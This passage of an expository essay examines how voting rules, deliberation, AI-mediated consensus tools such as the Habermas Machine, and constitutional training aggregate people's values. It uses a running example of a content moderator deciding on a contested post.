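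Abia and colleagues consider having the group leave out any value whose meaning varies too much between people, or split it into two, such as public and private security. They also consider having the group produce several value systems instead of one if people fall into clear clusters.

To combine value systems whose meanings are close enough, they suggest choosing the collective system that minimises

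(d₁ᵖ + d₂ᵖ + … + dₙᵖ)^(1/p)

where dᵢ is the distance between the collective system and person *i*'s system. With *p* = 1, the rule minimises the total distance. As *p* grows, it gives more weight to the people who are furthest away, and in the limit it minimises the largest distance. Suppose each person reports a priority for free speech between 0 and 1, with the rest going to safety. Everyone in Group A reports 1 and everyone in Group B reports 0.

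| | Free speech priority, 51 in Group A and 49 in Group B | Free speech priority, 90 in Group A and 10 in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *p* = 2 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| *p* = ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The choice of *p* therefore determines whether the smaller group has no influence, influence in proportion to its size, or as much influence as the larger group. Abia and colleagues describe *p* = 1 as utilitarian and *p* = ∞ as fair in John Rawls's sense, and leave the choice to whoever runs the process. With *p* = ∞, a single member of Group B would have as much influence as 99 members of Group A. A priority of 0.50 would also result if every user cared equally about both values, so, as with a tied vote, readers can't tell from the number that the groups are opposed.

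*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) proposes separate agreements within several groups instead of one consensus, which may represent people badly when they differ widely. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a society's value system as one shared set of meanings, several sets of priorities, and an assignment of each person to one of those sets. If Groups A and B agree about what free speech and safety mean, this definition records their disagreement over priorities accurately, but it doesn't determine which group's priorities the moderator should apply to the post.

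Researchers also end up with rankings when they try to learn people's values from their writing. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) uses people's choices and their written reasons to estimate how each person ranks a list of values. The paper acknowledges that someone may be unable to compare two values, but its method still gives everyone a complete ranking, partly because incomplete rankings are hard to combine fairly.

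Information about values can still improve a vote when few people take part. Abia and colleagues give the example of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. About 6.5% of Paris residents took part in 2023. An earlier study by Serramia and others found that combining participants' votes with a value system representing the whole population could largely satisfy both participants and non-participants. A platform could use the same approach if only its most active users voted on moderation rules.

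Abia and colleagues also propose judging a collective value system by the decisions it leads to. The best system would be the one whose ranking of actions differs least from the rankings that people's own value systems produce. This makes sense for a moderator, since people will mostly notice what it does to their posts. But the result then depends on rankings of actions again. If the platform compared rankings as the Kemeny rule does, it would choose Group A's value system and leave the post up.

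## Does deliberation change what a vote can represent?

Deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before they vote, might change the rankings that a vote combines. The political theorist Jon Elster described an ambitious view of deliberation, in which rational discussion would tend to make preferences unanimous and nobody would need to aggregate them. List (2002), in *Two concepts of agreement*, thinks unanimity will often be unrealistic. People can agree about every effect of a new industrial development and still disagree about whether the environmental damage outweighs the economic benefits.

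List proposes a more modest aim, meta-agreement. People agree substantively to the extent that they have the same preferences. They reach meta-agreement when they agree on what the question is about, meaning the dimension along which they compare the options. For example, people choosing between coal, gas and wind power might all come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, although some want the cheapest option and others the cleanest.

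Miller (1992) argued that discussion tends to produce single-peaked preferences, which can be arranged along one dimension and so prevent cycles under majority rule. Dryzek and List (2003) likewise argued in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* that deliberation can promote the conditions for meaningful democratic decisions. In the proposed mechanism, people first settle on a dimension, then agree where each option lies on it, and finally form single-peaked preferences along it. List regards the first step as the most demanding because it usually requires agreement about values, while the others depend on facts and consistent reasoning.

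Groups A and B don't need this help, since their rankings already fit on the line from leaving the post up, through labelling, to removal. The rankings of the two halves of the office that disagreed about ice cream also fit on a line, because any two opposite rankings do, whether or not anyone has a dimension in mind. List (2017) points out in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* that preferences can be both single-peaked and polarized.

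A shared line also protects least against majority cycles when two opposed groups are almost equal in size. The earlier example produced a majority cycle even though 102 of the 104 users had rankings that fitted the moderator's line.

### What happened in deliberative polls

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested the thesis with nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups and question competing experts, then answer the original questions again. The nine polls covered thirteen issues, including energy policy in Texas, the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic. Between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five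 options on each issue.

The researchers measured the largest proportion of participants whose rankings fitted on a single line. It rose most in New Haven, Connecticut, from 51.5% to 80.3%, when participants considered how far neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. Across all thirteen issues it rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points, but the gains depended on how much public attention an issue had already received and how much participants knew after deliberating.

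| Earlier public attention | Average change, everyone | Better-informed participants | Less-informed participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (energy policies, tax sharing) | +14.1 points | +20.9 | +13.3 |
| Moderate (goals for energy policy) | +11.6 | +13.0 | +10.3 |
| High (monarchy, republic, local airport) | −0.6 | +8.1 | −10.6 |

The last two columns leave out three energy polls that asked too few factual questions.

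The polls are good evidence that preferences can become more orderly without becoming more alike. The researchers measured substantive agreement as the chance that two randomly drawn participants have the same favourite option, and it fell on nine of the thirteen issues. In one Texas poll it dropped from 54% to 28%, while the share of rankings that fitted on a line rose from 37% to 50%.

The increase in orderly rankings is weaker evidence that people had reached meta-agreement, because they could have produced such rankings by copying politicians they trusted. List and colleagues reply that the gains were larger among participants who knew more at the end, but those participants may have differed from the rest in other ways. An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion itself mattered. Half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half tax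 sharing. In both halves, the gain on tax sharing came largely or entirely around the time they discussed it.

The moderation dispute resembles the high-attention issues, where the average gain disappeared. But discussion can change the result of a vote without making rankings more orderly. Before the Australian poll, 21% of those who gave a first choice wanted a president appointed by parliament. Afterwards 64% did, and this option replaced a directly elected president as the majority winner. The share of rankings that fitted on a line fell from 83% to 78%. If discussion moved Groups A and B in this way, the change in the result would matter far more to the moderator than more orderly rankings would.

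### Must people describe the conflict in the same way?

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that meta-agreement requires much more than its defenders suppose. They imagine someone whose first choice is to ban religious schools, whose second is to allow private ones, and whose last is to fund them publicly. An opponent ranks the three policies in reverse. Both can describe the dispute as one about how available religious education should be.

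In a public argument, though, people want to defend their choice as good in some respect. Few would recommend a policy as "the least liberal option". Ottonelli and Porello conclude that a shared dimension needs a value at each end, such as productivity and fairness, and that everyone must accept the two as opposites, so that a more productive policy is always less fair. People must also attach the same meanings to both words and agree about the facts that determine where each policy lies on the dimension.

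For Groups A and B, the two ends of the line would be free speech and safety. But some members of Group B see safety as a condition of free speech. To join the meta-agreement, they would have to accept that more safety means less free speech, which they dispute. Their rankings would fit on the line whether or not they accepted this.

Learning a fact can also make rankings less orderly. Suppose 25 of Group B's 49 members become convinced that warning labels attract readers, and the other 24 don't. The 25 now rank removal first, leaving the post up second and labelling last. No line fits everyone any longer, and the best one fits only 76 of the 100 users. A platform that judged the discussion by how many users fit the best line would conclude that the discussion had failed, even if labels do attract readers.

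Ottonelli and Porello also think meta-agreement undermines pluralism. Political opponents often disagree about what a word means. A libertarian, a conservative and a feminist who believes that the sexes have different needs may all appeal to gender equality while having different societies in mind. If everyone must adopt one meaning, some of them lose the words they use to state their views. If the rest of the group believes it has settled the dimension, it may also treat someone whose ranking doesn't fit as irrational, even though she never shared its understanding of the issue.

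This is a strong objection to meta-agreement as a goal, but it doesn't refute the polling results. Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion might make people's rankings single-peaked, or even identical, while they still understand the issue differently. The platform therefore can't infer from such rankings that its users agree about what is at stake.

### Can an AI mediator find common ground?

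The rankings of Groups A and B already fit on a line, so discussion has to help in some other way. It could reveal a value the groups share, correct a mistaken belief about what removal does, or produce an option that nobody had proposed. Each of these requires people to supply more than a ranking.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In groups of about five, participants wrote privately about a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Their texts averaged 65 words and usually gave a position and a justification. A language model used these texts to draft several statements meant to express the group's common ground. Participants ranked the drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then produced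 revised drafts, which participants also ranked.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, a member of each group acted as a human mediator and was promised a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals and received no criticisms to work from, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms a skilled human. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the initial ones in about two-thirds of cases.

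Tessler and colleagues measured how divided a group was by the gap between the shares of its members on each side of a question. A group split three to two has a gap of 20 percentage points, and a unanimous group has a gap of 100. The gap grew by about eight points on average after AI mediation. It didn't change among 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

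Groups A and B are now two points apart, so an eight-point change would widen the gap to ten, a split of 55 to 45, which is still far from agreement. Initial majorities also grew somewhat more often than minorities, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%.

The statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. The researchers converted each text into numbers that placed it between agreement and disagreement, then estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions received a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, which were written after minorities had been able to object.

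The system had mixed results on divisive questions. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population, support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no change on Brexit. They also vetted all their questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, so the experiments provide little evidence of how the system would handle a dispute over an attack on a minority.

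### Votes on drafts and principles

The Habermas Machine still aggregates preferences. Before participants see any drafts, a reward model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The same rule then combines participants' own rankings. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the system, the simulated election based on predicted rankings contributed more than any other part of the system to the statements' popularity.

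Suppose the system offers Groups A and B three drafts. One defends leaving such posts up, one defends removing them, and the third says platforms should protect open debate while taking people's dignity seriously. If each group ranks its own draft first and the third draft second, Group A's draft wins by 51 to 49. But if two members of Group A rank the third draft first, the third draft beats each of the others by 51 to 49. The groups would then have a statement that most users prefer to either alternative, but the moderator still wouldn't know whether to remove the post.

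The essay warns that a model may predict some people's rankings less accurately than others', for instance because they don't write in standard English, and that the vote would then underrepresent them. It suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

According to the essay, a system that seeks the approval of thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. The essay proposes working in stages, so that 1,000 residents would first find common ground at 100 tables of ten, then in clusters of ten tables, and finally all together. People could inspect the statements from every stage. But if Group B had four members at each table and every table's statement reflected only the majority's view, the opinions of 400 people would be missing from the second stage onwards.

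Generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, represents participants with several statements instead of a single text. A language model writes statements from participants' free-form opinions and predicts how well each statement would represent each person. A selection rule then chooses a short list so that every sufficiently large group of like-minded people should have a statement that represents it. In a survey about personalised chatbots, 93 of 100 people felt mostly or perfectly represented by a list of five statements. Such a list could express the positions of both Group A and Group B, but a moderator can't carry out both.

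In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Pol.is to collect principles for guiding an AI system from about 1,000 Americans. In this project, called Collective Constitutional AI, they selected principles that had support across opinion groups. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting list, or constitution. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own constitution and performed about as well in other tests.

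Pol.is can score a statement by multiplying the shares of each opinion group that agree with it. A principle that 80% of Group A and 80% of Group B accept would score 0.64. "Put free speech first" would score close to zero if everyone in Group A accepted it and everyone in Group B rejected it. This scoring protects each group from principles it rejects, but it also removes the central dispute from the constitution.

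The dispute can return during training. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, constitutional training repeatedly draws one principle from the list and asks a language model to revise its answer to follow it. A model also uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better. Suppose one accepted principle protects lawful expression and another protects people from degradation. The post falls under both, and nothing in the list determines which should prevail. Halpern and colleagues note that someone must still use discretion when principles conflict, and that a constitution is itself a product of aggregated preferences.

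In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers from its models and explain their choices. It compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and the company revised some passages where they didn't. Such explanations can show why people object to a rule, but OpenAI decided which objections to act on.

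### Shared policies and vague words

Critics can object that a consensus text may hide a conflict instead of resolving it. Members of both groups could sign a statement that the platform should remove posts that "prevent equal participation". Group A might take this to mean threats that drive people off the platform, while Group B might also include any post that denies a minority's equal standing. They would have agreed on the wording, but they would disagree again when the platform had to decide on a post that denies a minority's equal standing without threatening anyone.

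Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not be a single shared view. A statement can describe several opinions, and people may endorse it as the fair outcome of a discussion, a "settled disagreement" on which later proposals can build. Participants' answers give this some support. They reported no change in their view in about 60% of rounds, yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than what they had first written. We would also expect these answers if some statements were vague enough for people to read their own views into them.

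People can also agree on a definite policy while keeping different reasons for it. Ottonelli and Porello point out that feminists and liberals of many schools have supported gender quotas in the name of equality, often while making clear that they had different ideas of an equal society. They also imagine feminists who support legal abortion but favor banning certain practices as unsafe. These feminists might agree to the ban only if they could openly state their disagreement with campaigners who oppose abortion altogether.

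This kind of agreement differs from the spurious unanimity that Mongin criticizes, because people's reasons need not conflict. Suppose both groups accept the rule suggested earlier, which leaves the post up but prevents a flood of replies. Group A accepts it because the post remains open to criticism, and Group B accepts it because the people under attack can still take part. Both reasons can be sound together, and neither group has to adopt the other's vision of flourishing.

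A platform could check whether groups with different reasons agree on a policy or only on vague wording by asking members of each group to apply the proposed text to the same 20 old posts, without seeing one another's answers. If Group A would remove two posts and Group B would remove fifteen, they haven't agreed on a policy. Their different reasons matter much less if they treat nearly all the posts alike.

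The reasons would still be worth recording. If the platform later found that the limit on replies also kept out most of the post's critics, Group A would lose its reason for supporting the rule while Group B might keep its own. The platform would know to consult the groups again only if it had recorded their reasons as well as the unanimous vote.

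## What does collective decision-making lose when only rankings count?

Suppose the platform's users have discussed the post, nobody has changed their mind, and the moderator leaves it up because Group A outnumbers Group B by 51 to 49. To have a valid objection, Group B's members must name something that this procedure didn't give them and another could have. Losing isn't enough, since someone loses almost every vote.

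In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) reads social choice theory as treating politics as a means to an end, with the private vote as the decisive political act and the best compromise between people's existing, opposed interests as the goal. He compares this view of politics to a market and thinks it overlooks that people may misstate their preferences strategically, that they may not have formed them freely, and that justice requires more than efficiency. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly contrasts customers with citizens. A dissatisfied customer can take her money elsewhere, while a citizen shares public goods with everyone else and has to give other people reasons if she wants to change them. Users subject to the moderator's rule are in the same position as the citizen.

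### Reasons that the losing side can contest

John Rawls expected reasonable people to keep disagreeing about religion and morality, so he concluded that citizens who exercise political power over one another should justify it with reasons that others could accept without adopting a new religion or moral philosophy. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) apply this idea, known as public justification, to AI. They criticise two common goals for AI systems, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", partly because neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects.

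Suppose a user asks why a post attacking her is still up. If the platform has only rankings, it can answer that more people wanted it up. This is a reason to follow the vote, and she can contest it only by disputing the count or the procedure. If the platform also gives the majority's reason, that people can reply to posts that attack them, she can test whether this is true. If the author's followers bury every reply under hundreds of insults, she has grounds to ask for a new decision without having to persuade anyone to put safety above free speech.

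However, public justification would not settle the dispute. People of many faiths and philosophies accept both self-government and equal standing as political ideals, so each group already has a reason that meets Rawls's standard. Rawls expected citizens to vote in a stand-off like this. His standard limits which reasons a platform may rely on, but those reasons can support several options.

### The chance to persuade and be persuaded

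Elster writes that speaking "with the voice of reason" also means "exposing oneself to reason". If a member of Group A says publicly that everyone should be able to hear every lawful opinion, others can ask why he doesn't mind when attacks drive some speakers away. He would never have to answer that question if he only cast a secret ballot.

Group B needs to win over only two of Group A's 51 members, and the deliberation experiments in the previous section produced larger shifts than that. Voting still allows for persuasion, since elections have campaigns and the losers can try again at the next one. People have less opportunity to persuade one another in AI training, where raters can compare answers without ever hearing each other's reasons. The same is true of a system that learns continuously from clicks, because there is no deadline for making a case.

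Public argument also burdens some people more than others. A user attacked by the post might have to defend her equal standing in front of the author's followers, while most members of Group A would risk nothing by speaking. The platform could collect arguments anonymously, circulate them, and then hold a secret ballot.

### Protection from majorities that exclude people

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that an AI system should not adopt whatever values people happen to hold. They report that well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. Many of those adults disagree with the majority, but a majority vote would override them. If users in such a country voted to hide all posts by same-sex couples, a rule that used only rankings would give the platform no grounds to refuse.

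The same thing can happen without a formal vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators fail to notice a form of discrimination, such as an antisemitic trope, a model trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving some people a veto, choosing annotators from among those a harm would affect most, or, where people disagree sharply, giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. One argument for favouring the people affected is that they often know more about the harm.

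Suppose ten of the 100 users belong to the minority that the post attacks, nine of them in Group B and one in Group A. If the platform gave each of their votes a weight of 1.5, removing the post would beat leaving it up by 53.5 to 51.5. With a weight of 1.2, leaving it up would win by 51.2 to 50.8. The rankings give no basis for choosing between these weights. The post's author could also claim special treatment, since removal affects him more than anyone else. If he and the ten users each had a veto, the platform could not adopt any rule.

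A platform can also protect minorities by limiting what people may vote on. Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals hold against a collective and that "resist aggregation". For example, the platform could guarantee that no vote will set stricter rules for one group's posts than for another's. This would block the plan to hide posts by same-sex couples without anyone having to examine the voters' motives. It would not settle what the moderator should do with the original post, because both groups can appeal to rights. Gabriel notes more generally that people widely accept rights against being harmed, but that these rights give little guidance about which goals to pursue, while more ambitious rights give more guidance but have less support.

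### Posts that nobody voted on

A vote about one post gives a moderator little help with the next, as the earlier example of a reclaimed slur showed. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) discusses a harder case, the photograph known as "Napalm Girl". It shows a naked child, who is still alive as an adult, and it documents the horrors of war and has great historical importance. A moderator trained only on votes about other posts might treat it as child nudity or as journalism, depending on which old posts it most resembled.

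Written principles can help. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* points out that the public can evaluate principles more easily than large datasets of individual choices, because principles are easier to understand. Lawyers reason from both principles and past cases. Caputo compares these two practices with methods for aligning AI, and relates them to Ronald Dworkin's account of law as a matter of principle and Cass Sunstein's of legal reasoning by analogy. The platform could ask users to decide 20 varied posts and briefly explain each decision. For each new post, the moderator would find the most similar decided cases and check whether the reasons for those decisions still applied.

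Defenders of aggregation can reply that a model trained on enough rankings might predict how people would vote on a new post. This is plausible for routine abuse, where new posts look much like old ones, but less so for an image whose importance depends on history. If the prediction were wrong for such an image, users would have no stated principle to cite against it.

### A record of what was given up

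When the moderator leaves the post up, it protects open debate but fails to protect the people under attack, and the result alone doesn't show this harm. *Political Liberalism and Residues of Justice* argues that even ideal liberal democracies, acting legitimately, will morally fail some citizens. These citizens have good reason to feel partly alienated and resentful, and the state has a duty to acknowledge what it has failed to give them. A platform isn't a state, and some users may find an acknowledgement without a remedy insulting. But if the platform admits how its decision harms Group B, it at least can't present the post as harmless because the vote favored keeping it up.

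Records also show whether the same people keep losing. Suppose the platform holds 20 votes and Group A wins each by 51 to 49. If new majorities formed on every question, a user with an even chance of losing each vote would lose all 20 about once in a million times. Here, 49 out of 100 people lose all 20. Rankings alone can reveal this pattern if each person's ballots are kept together, but they can't show whether those 49 people gave up something minor or lost the same important protection 20 times.

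### Why count votes without judging reasons?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority voting for people who disagree about justice but still need a common decision. A vote doesn't require anyone to pretend that the disagreement has gone away, and it gives each person's view the most weight it can have while everyone's views count equally. Gabriel also cites Waldron for the point that majority voting reflects the value of autonomy, because more people end up living under rules they have endorsed. In the moderator's case, that means only 51 people instead of 49, but any rule that let Group B decide would have to give its members' views more weight.

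The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that democracy treats people as equals in a way they can all see. Because groups A and B disagree about whether equality requires removing the post, neither outcome can show both groups that the platform regards them as equals, but an equal vote can. This argument is weaker for users who have lost 20 votes in a row, and Christiano accepts that persistent minorities limit the authority of majority decisions.

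Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why AI developers might need a vote. If we knew which moral view was correct, we could justify the moderator's rule by showing that it followed from that view. Since we don't, the justification has a gap, which democratic procedures are meant to fill by giving everyone affected a say. But these procedures rest on their own moral assumptions, such as that votes should be equal, and some people might reasonably reject those assumptions.

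Experts could also try to fill the gap without a vote. Under one rule that Steingrüber and Baum discuss, the experts would estimate the probability that each moral view is correct, score every option on each view, and choose the option with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose they give Group A's view a probability of 60% and Group B's 40%. On Group A's view, leaving the post up scores 10, labelling it 7 and removing it 0. On Group B's view, the scores are 0, 7 and 10. The weighted averages are 6, 7 and 4, so the moderator would label the post. If labelling scored 5 on both views, the post would stay up. The decision would therefore depend on numbers the experts had chosen, and neither group would have much reason to accept them.

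Some people defend voting because they expect it to give better answers. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. The theorem could help the platform decide whether removal drives readers towards a post. It is harder to apply to the conflict between free speech and equal standing because, as Steingrüber and Baum point out, it assumes that the question has a correct answer, which people who turn to voting out of moral uncertainty may doubt. Voters also don't judge independently if they get their information from the same sources.

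Counting votes also gives nobody the power to assess people's reasons. A company with that power could dismiss any inconvenient vote as insincere. The chatbot interview about abortion shows that a person's view can get lost even without bad intentions. Rankings leave much less room for reinterpretation and are easy to collect and check. Two people who recount 100 ballots should get the same totals, but their summaries of 100 essays would probably differ.

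This protection covers little beyond the count, because somebody still decides who may vote, which options appear and which rule combines the ballots. Baum and Slavkovik argue that these are moral decisions, so a developer who adopts social choice methods to avoid moral theory only moves the moral questions, often to where the public can't see them. A platform can reduce this danger by fixing and publishing the rule before anyone votes.

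The democratic defence also seems unlikely to extend to RLHF. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that RLHF, crowdsourced moral judgments and training on a written constitution neither provide good evidence that a controversial output is right nor make it politically legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting rules into a system, and that either experts or the public could choose the rules. If they are right, RLHF is compatible with democracy but doesn't provide it. Waldron's and Christiano's arguments concern people who vote on rules they will live under, so they give little support to a moderator trained on the choices of a few hundred paid raters.

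A platform also owes people more justification when they can't easily go elsewhere. In one of Steingrüber and Baum's examples, an AI assistant refuses to buy meat. This doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to a shop, but it might if everyone had to shop through that assistant. They therefore recommend safeguards against AI monopolies. In moderation, competition helps authors more than the people their posts attack. An author can publish a removed post on another platform, but if the post stays up, the people it attacks can't stop others from reading it by leaving.

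### How other proposals would handle the post

Gabriel contrasts two ways of combining people's views. Under continuous aggregation, a system keeps collecting preferences and follows them as they change. If two members of Group A switched sides on Tuesday and back on Thursday, the moderator would remove the post and then restore it. Under the democratic approach, people choose principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement, and the system applies them. People might delegate minor rules, but the system's fundamental goals would need stronger endorsement.

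On this approach, the users might vote once a year on how to treat lawful attacks. If they still split 51 to 49, Group A's principle would win, but Group B would know the rule in advance and have a year to argue against it. Gabriel thinks this kind of endorsement can make principles binding in a way that good arguments alone cannot, but he concedes that the paradoxes of voting may return when people vote on principles.

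Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI systems should follow principles that result from fair processes. They consider the instruction "be harmless" incomplete, and the moderator's case shows why, since someone can claim to be harmed whether the post stays or goes. Under their proposal, Groups A and B don't have to agree about the post if they can agree on a fair way to choose the principle. But they may also disagree about what is fair. Group A could say that fairness means one vote each, while Group B could say that the people under attack deserve a greater say.

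*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, supports a position closer to Group B's. It uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends some randomness in algorithmic decisions. If Group B's claims were together twice as strong as Group A's, a lottery between their policies might give Group B's a two-in-three chance. Someone would first have to measure the claims' strength, and the groups would probably disagree about the measurements.

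Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a contractualist approach, in which an AI system's stakeholders negotiate norms for its particular role. On the more demanding version, each norm must be justifiable to every stakeholder on grounds that none could reasonably reject. For the moderator, Group A might agree to remove posts that single out a private person, and Group B might agree to leave up general attacks on a group's beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms like these more easily than on a single scale for ranking all consequences.

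If negotiations fail, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree on, or letting each side run its own system when this does little harm to others. Separate systems cannot work for a post that everyone can see. Hypothetical agreement would produce a decision, but it would give considerable power to whoever works out what the groups would accept, and each group could deny that it would have accepted the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people will at least agree on minimal standards to avoid the worst outcomes.

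Kazeev and Phan object that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. They want a fixed floor of standards that no vote or negotiation can override. An AI system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's problem, and must remain accurate, honest and lawful. Above this floor, it may adapt to local conventions and to disagreements in which neither side is plainly wrong by an external standard. They answer the charge of cultural bias by arguing that each part of the floor has such a standard. For example, we can check accuracy against the facts, but we can learn which gender roles people prefer only by asking them.

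The floor would stop the moderator from labelling the post "false" if it contained no false claim, or from lying to its author about why it was removed. It would not resolve the disagreement between the groups, because the post is lawful and the moderator can leave it up, label it or remove it without deceiving anyone. Kazeev and Phan would treat this as a legitimate trade-off and have an AI system present the range of reasonable views, but that doesn't help a moderator that must decide what to do with the post.

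The floor may also protect minorities less than Kazeev and Phan intend. They count an AI system's refusal to endorse caste segregation among the commitments that no majority should override. Yet a rule that hid every post by a same-sex couple could be lawful in some countries, openly announced and applied to everyone in the same way. If the platform made no false claim about such couples, it is unclear which part of the floor the rule would violate. Kazeev and Phan could add equal treatment to the floor, but Groups A and B disagree about what that requires.

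None of these proposals removes the disagreement. *Societal and technological progress* recommends designing for lasting disagreement from the start. It argues that rational people would probably not converge on one ethics even under ideal conditions, and proposes managing conflict through rules that communities can adapt and through several centres of authority. The moderator would then need rules about which authority decides on a post that crosses from one community into another.

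### What the platform could publish with the result

A platform could keep the vote and still provide much of what the rankings omit. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, suggest that AI systems should show which populations, datasets and perspectives contributed to an output, keep a record of how they reached it, and refer some conflicts to humans. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask for whom a system is aligned and at what cost, and that the communities it affects need ways to contest its decisions. For the moderator, this might mean publishing the following:

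| Published item | Can rankings supply it? | What a member of the losing group could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote totals for each pair of options | Yes | Check the count and see how close the result was |
| The majority's reasons and how many people gave each | No | Challenge a reason that depends on a false claim |
| A statement by the minority | No | Try to persuade voters before the next decision |
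| The rule's results on a set of old posts | No | Predict how the moderator will treat a new post |
| Who hears appeals, and on what grounds | No | Ask for a different decision on this post |

A large platform could not do this for every post, but it could once for each rule. Group B should choose who writes its statement, because a summary by the company or a language model might soften the complaint. Similarly, judges who disagree with a ruling often publish a dissent, which doesn't change the result but sometimes persuades later judges.

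When a platform publishes reasons as well as totals, people may give respectable reasons for votes they cast out of prejudice. The platform should not try to find out who is sincere, since that would restore the power that counting votes takes away. The stated reasons are still useful because others can ask the moderator to apply them consistently. If Group A's stated reason is that lawful opinions should stay up whoever holds them, Group B can check whether the moderator also leaves up lawful posts that attack members of Group A.
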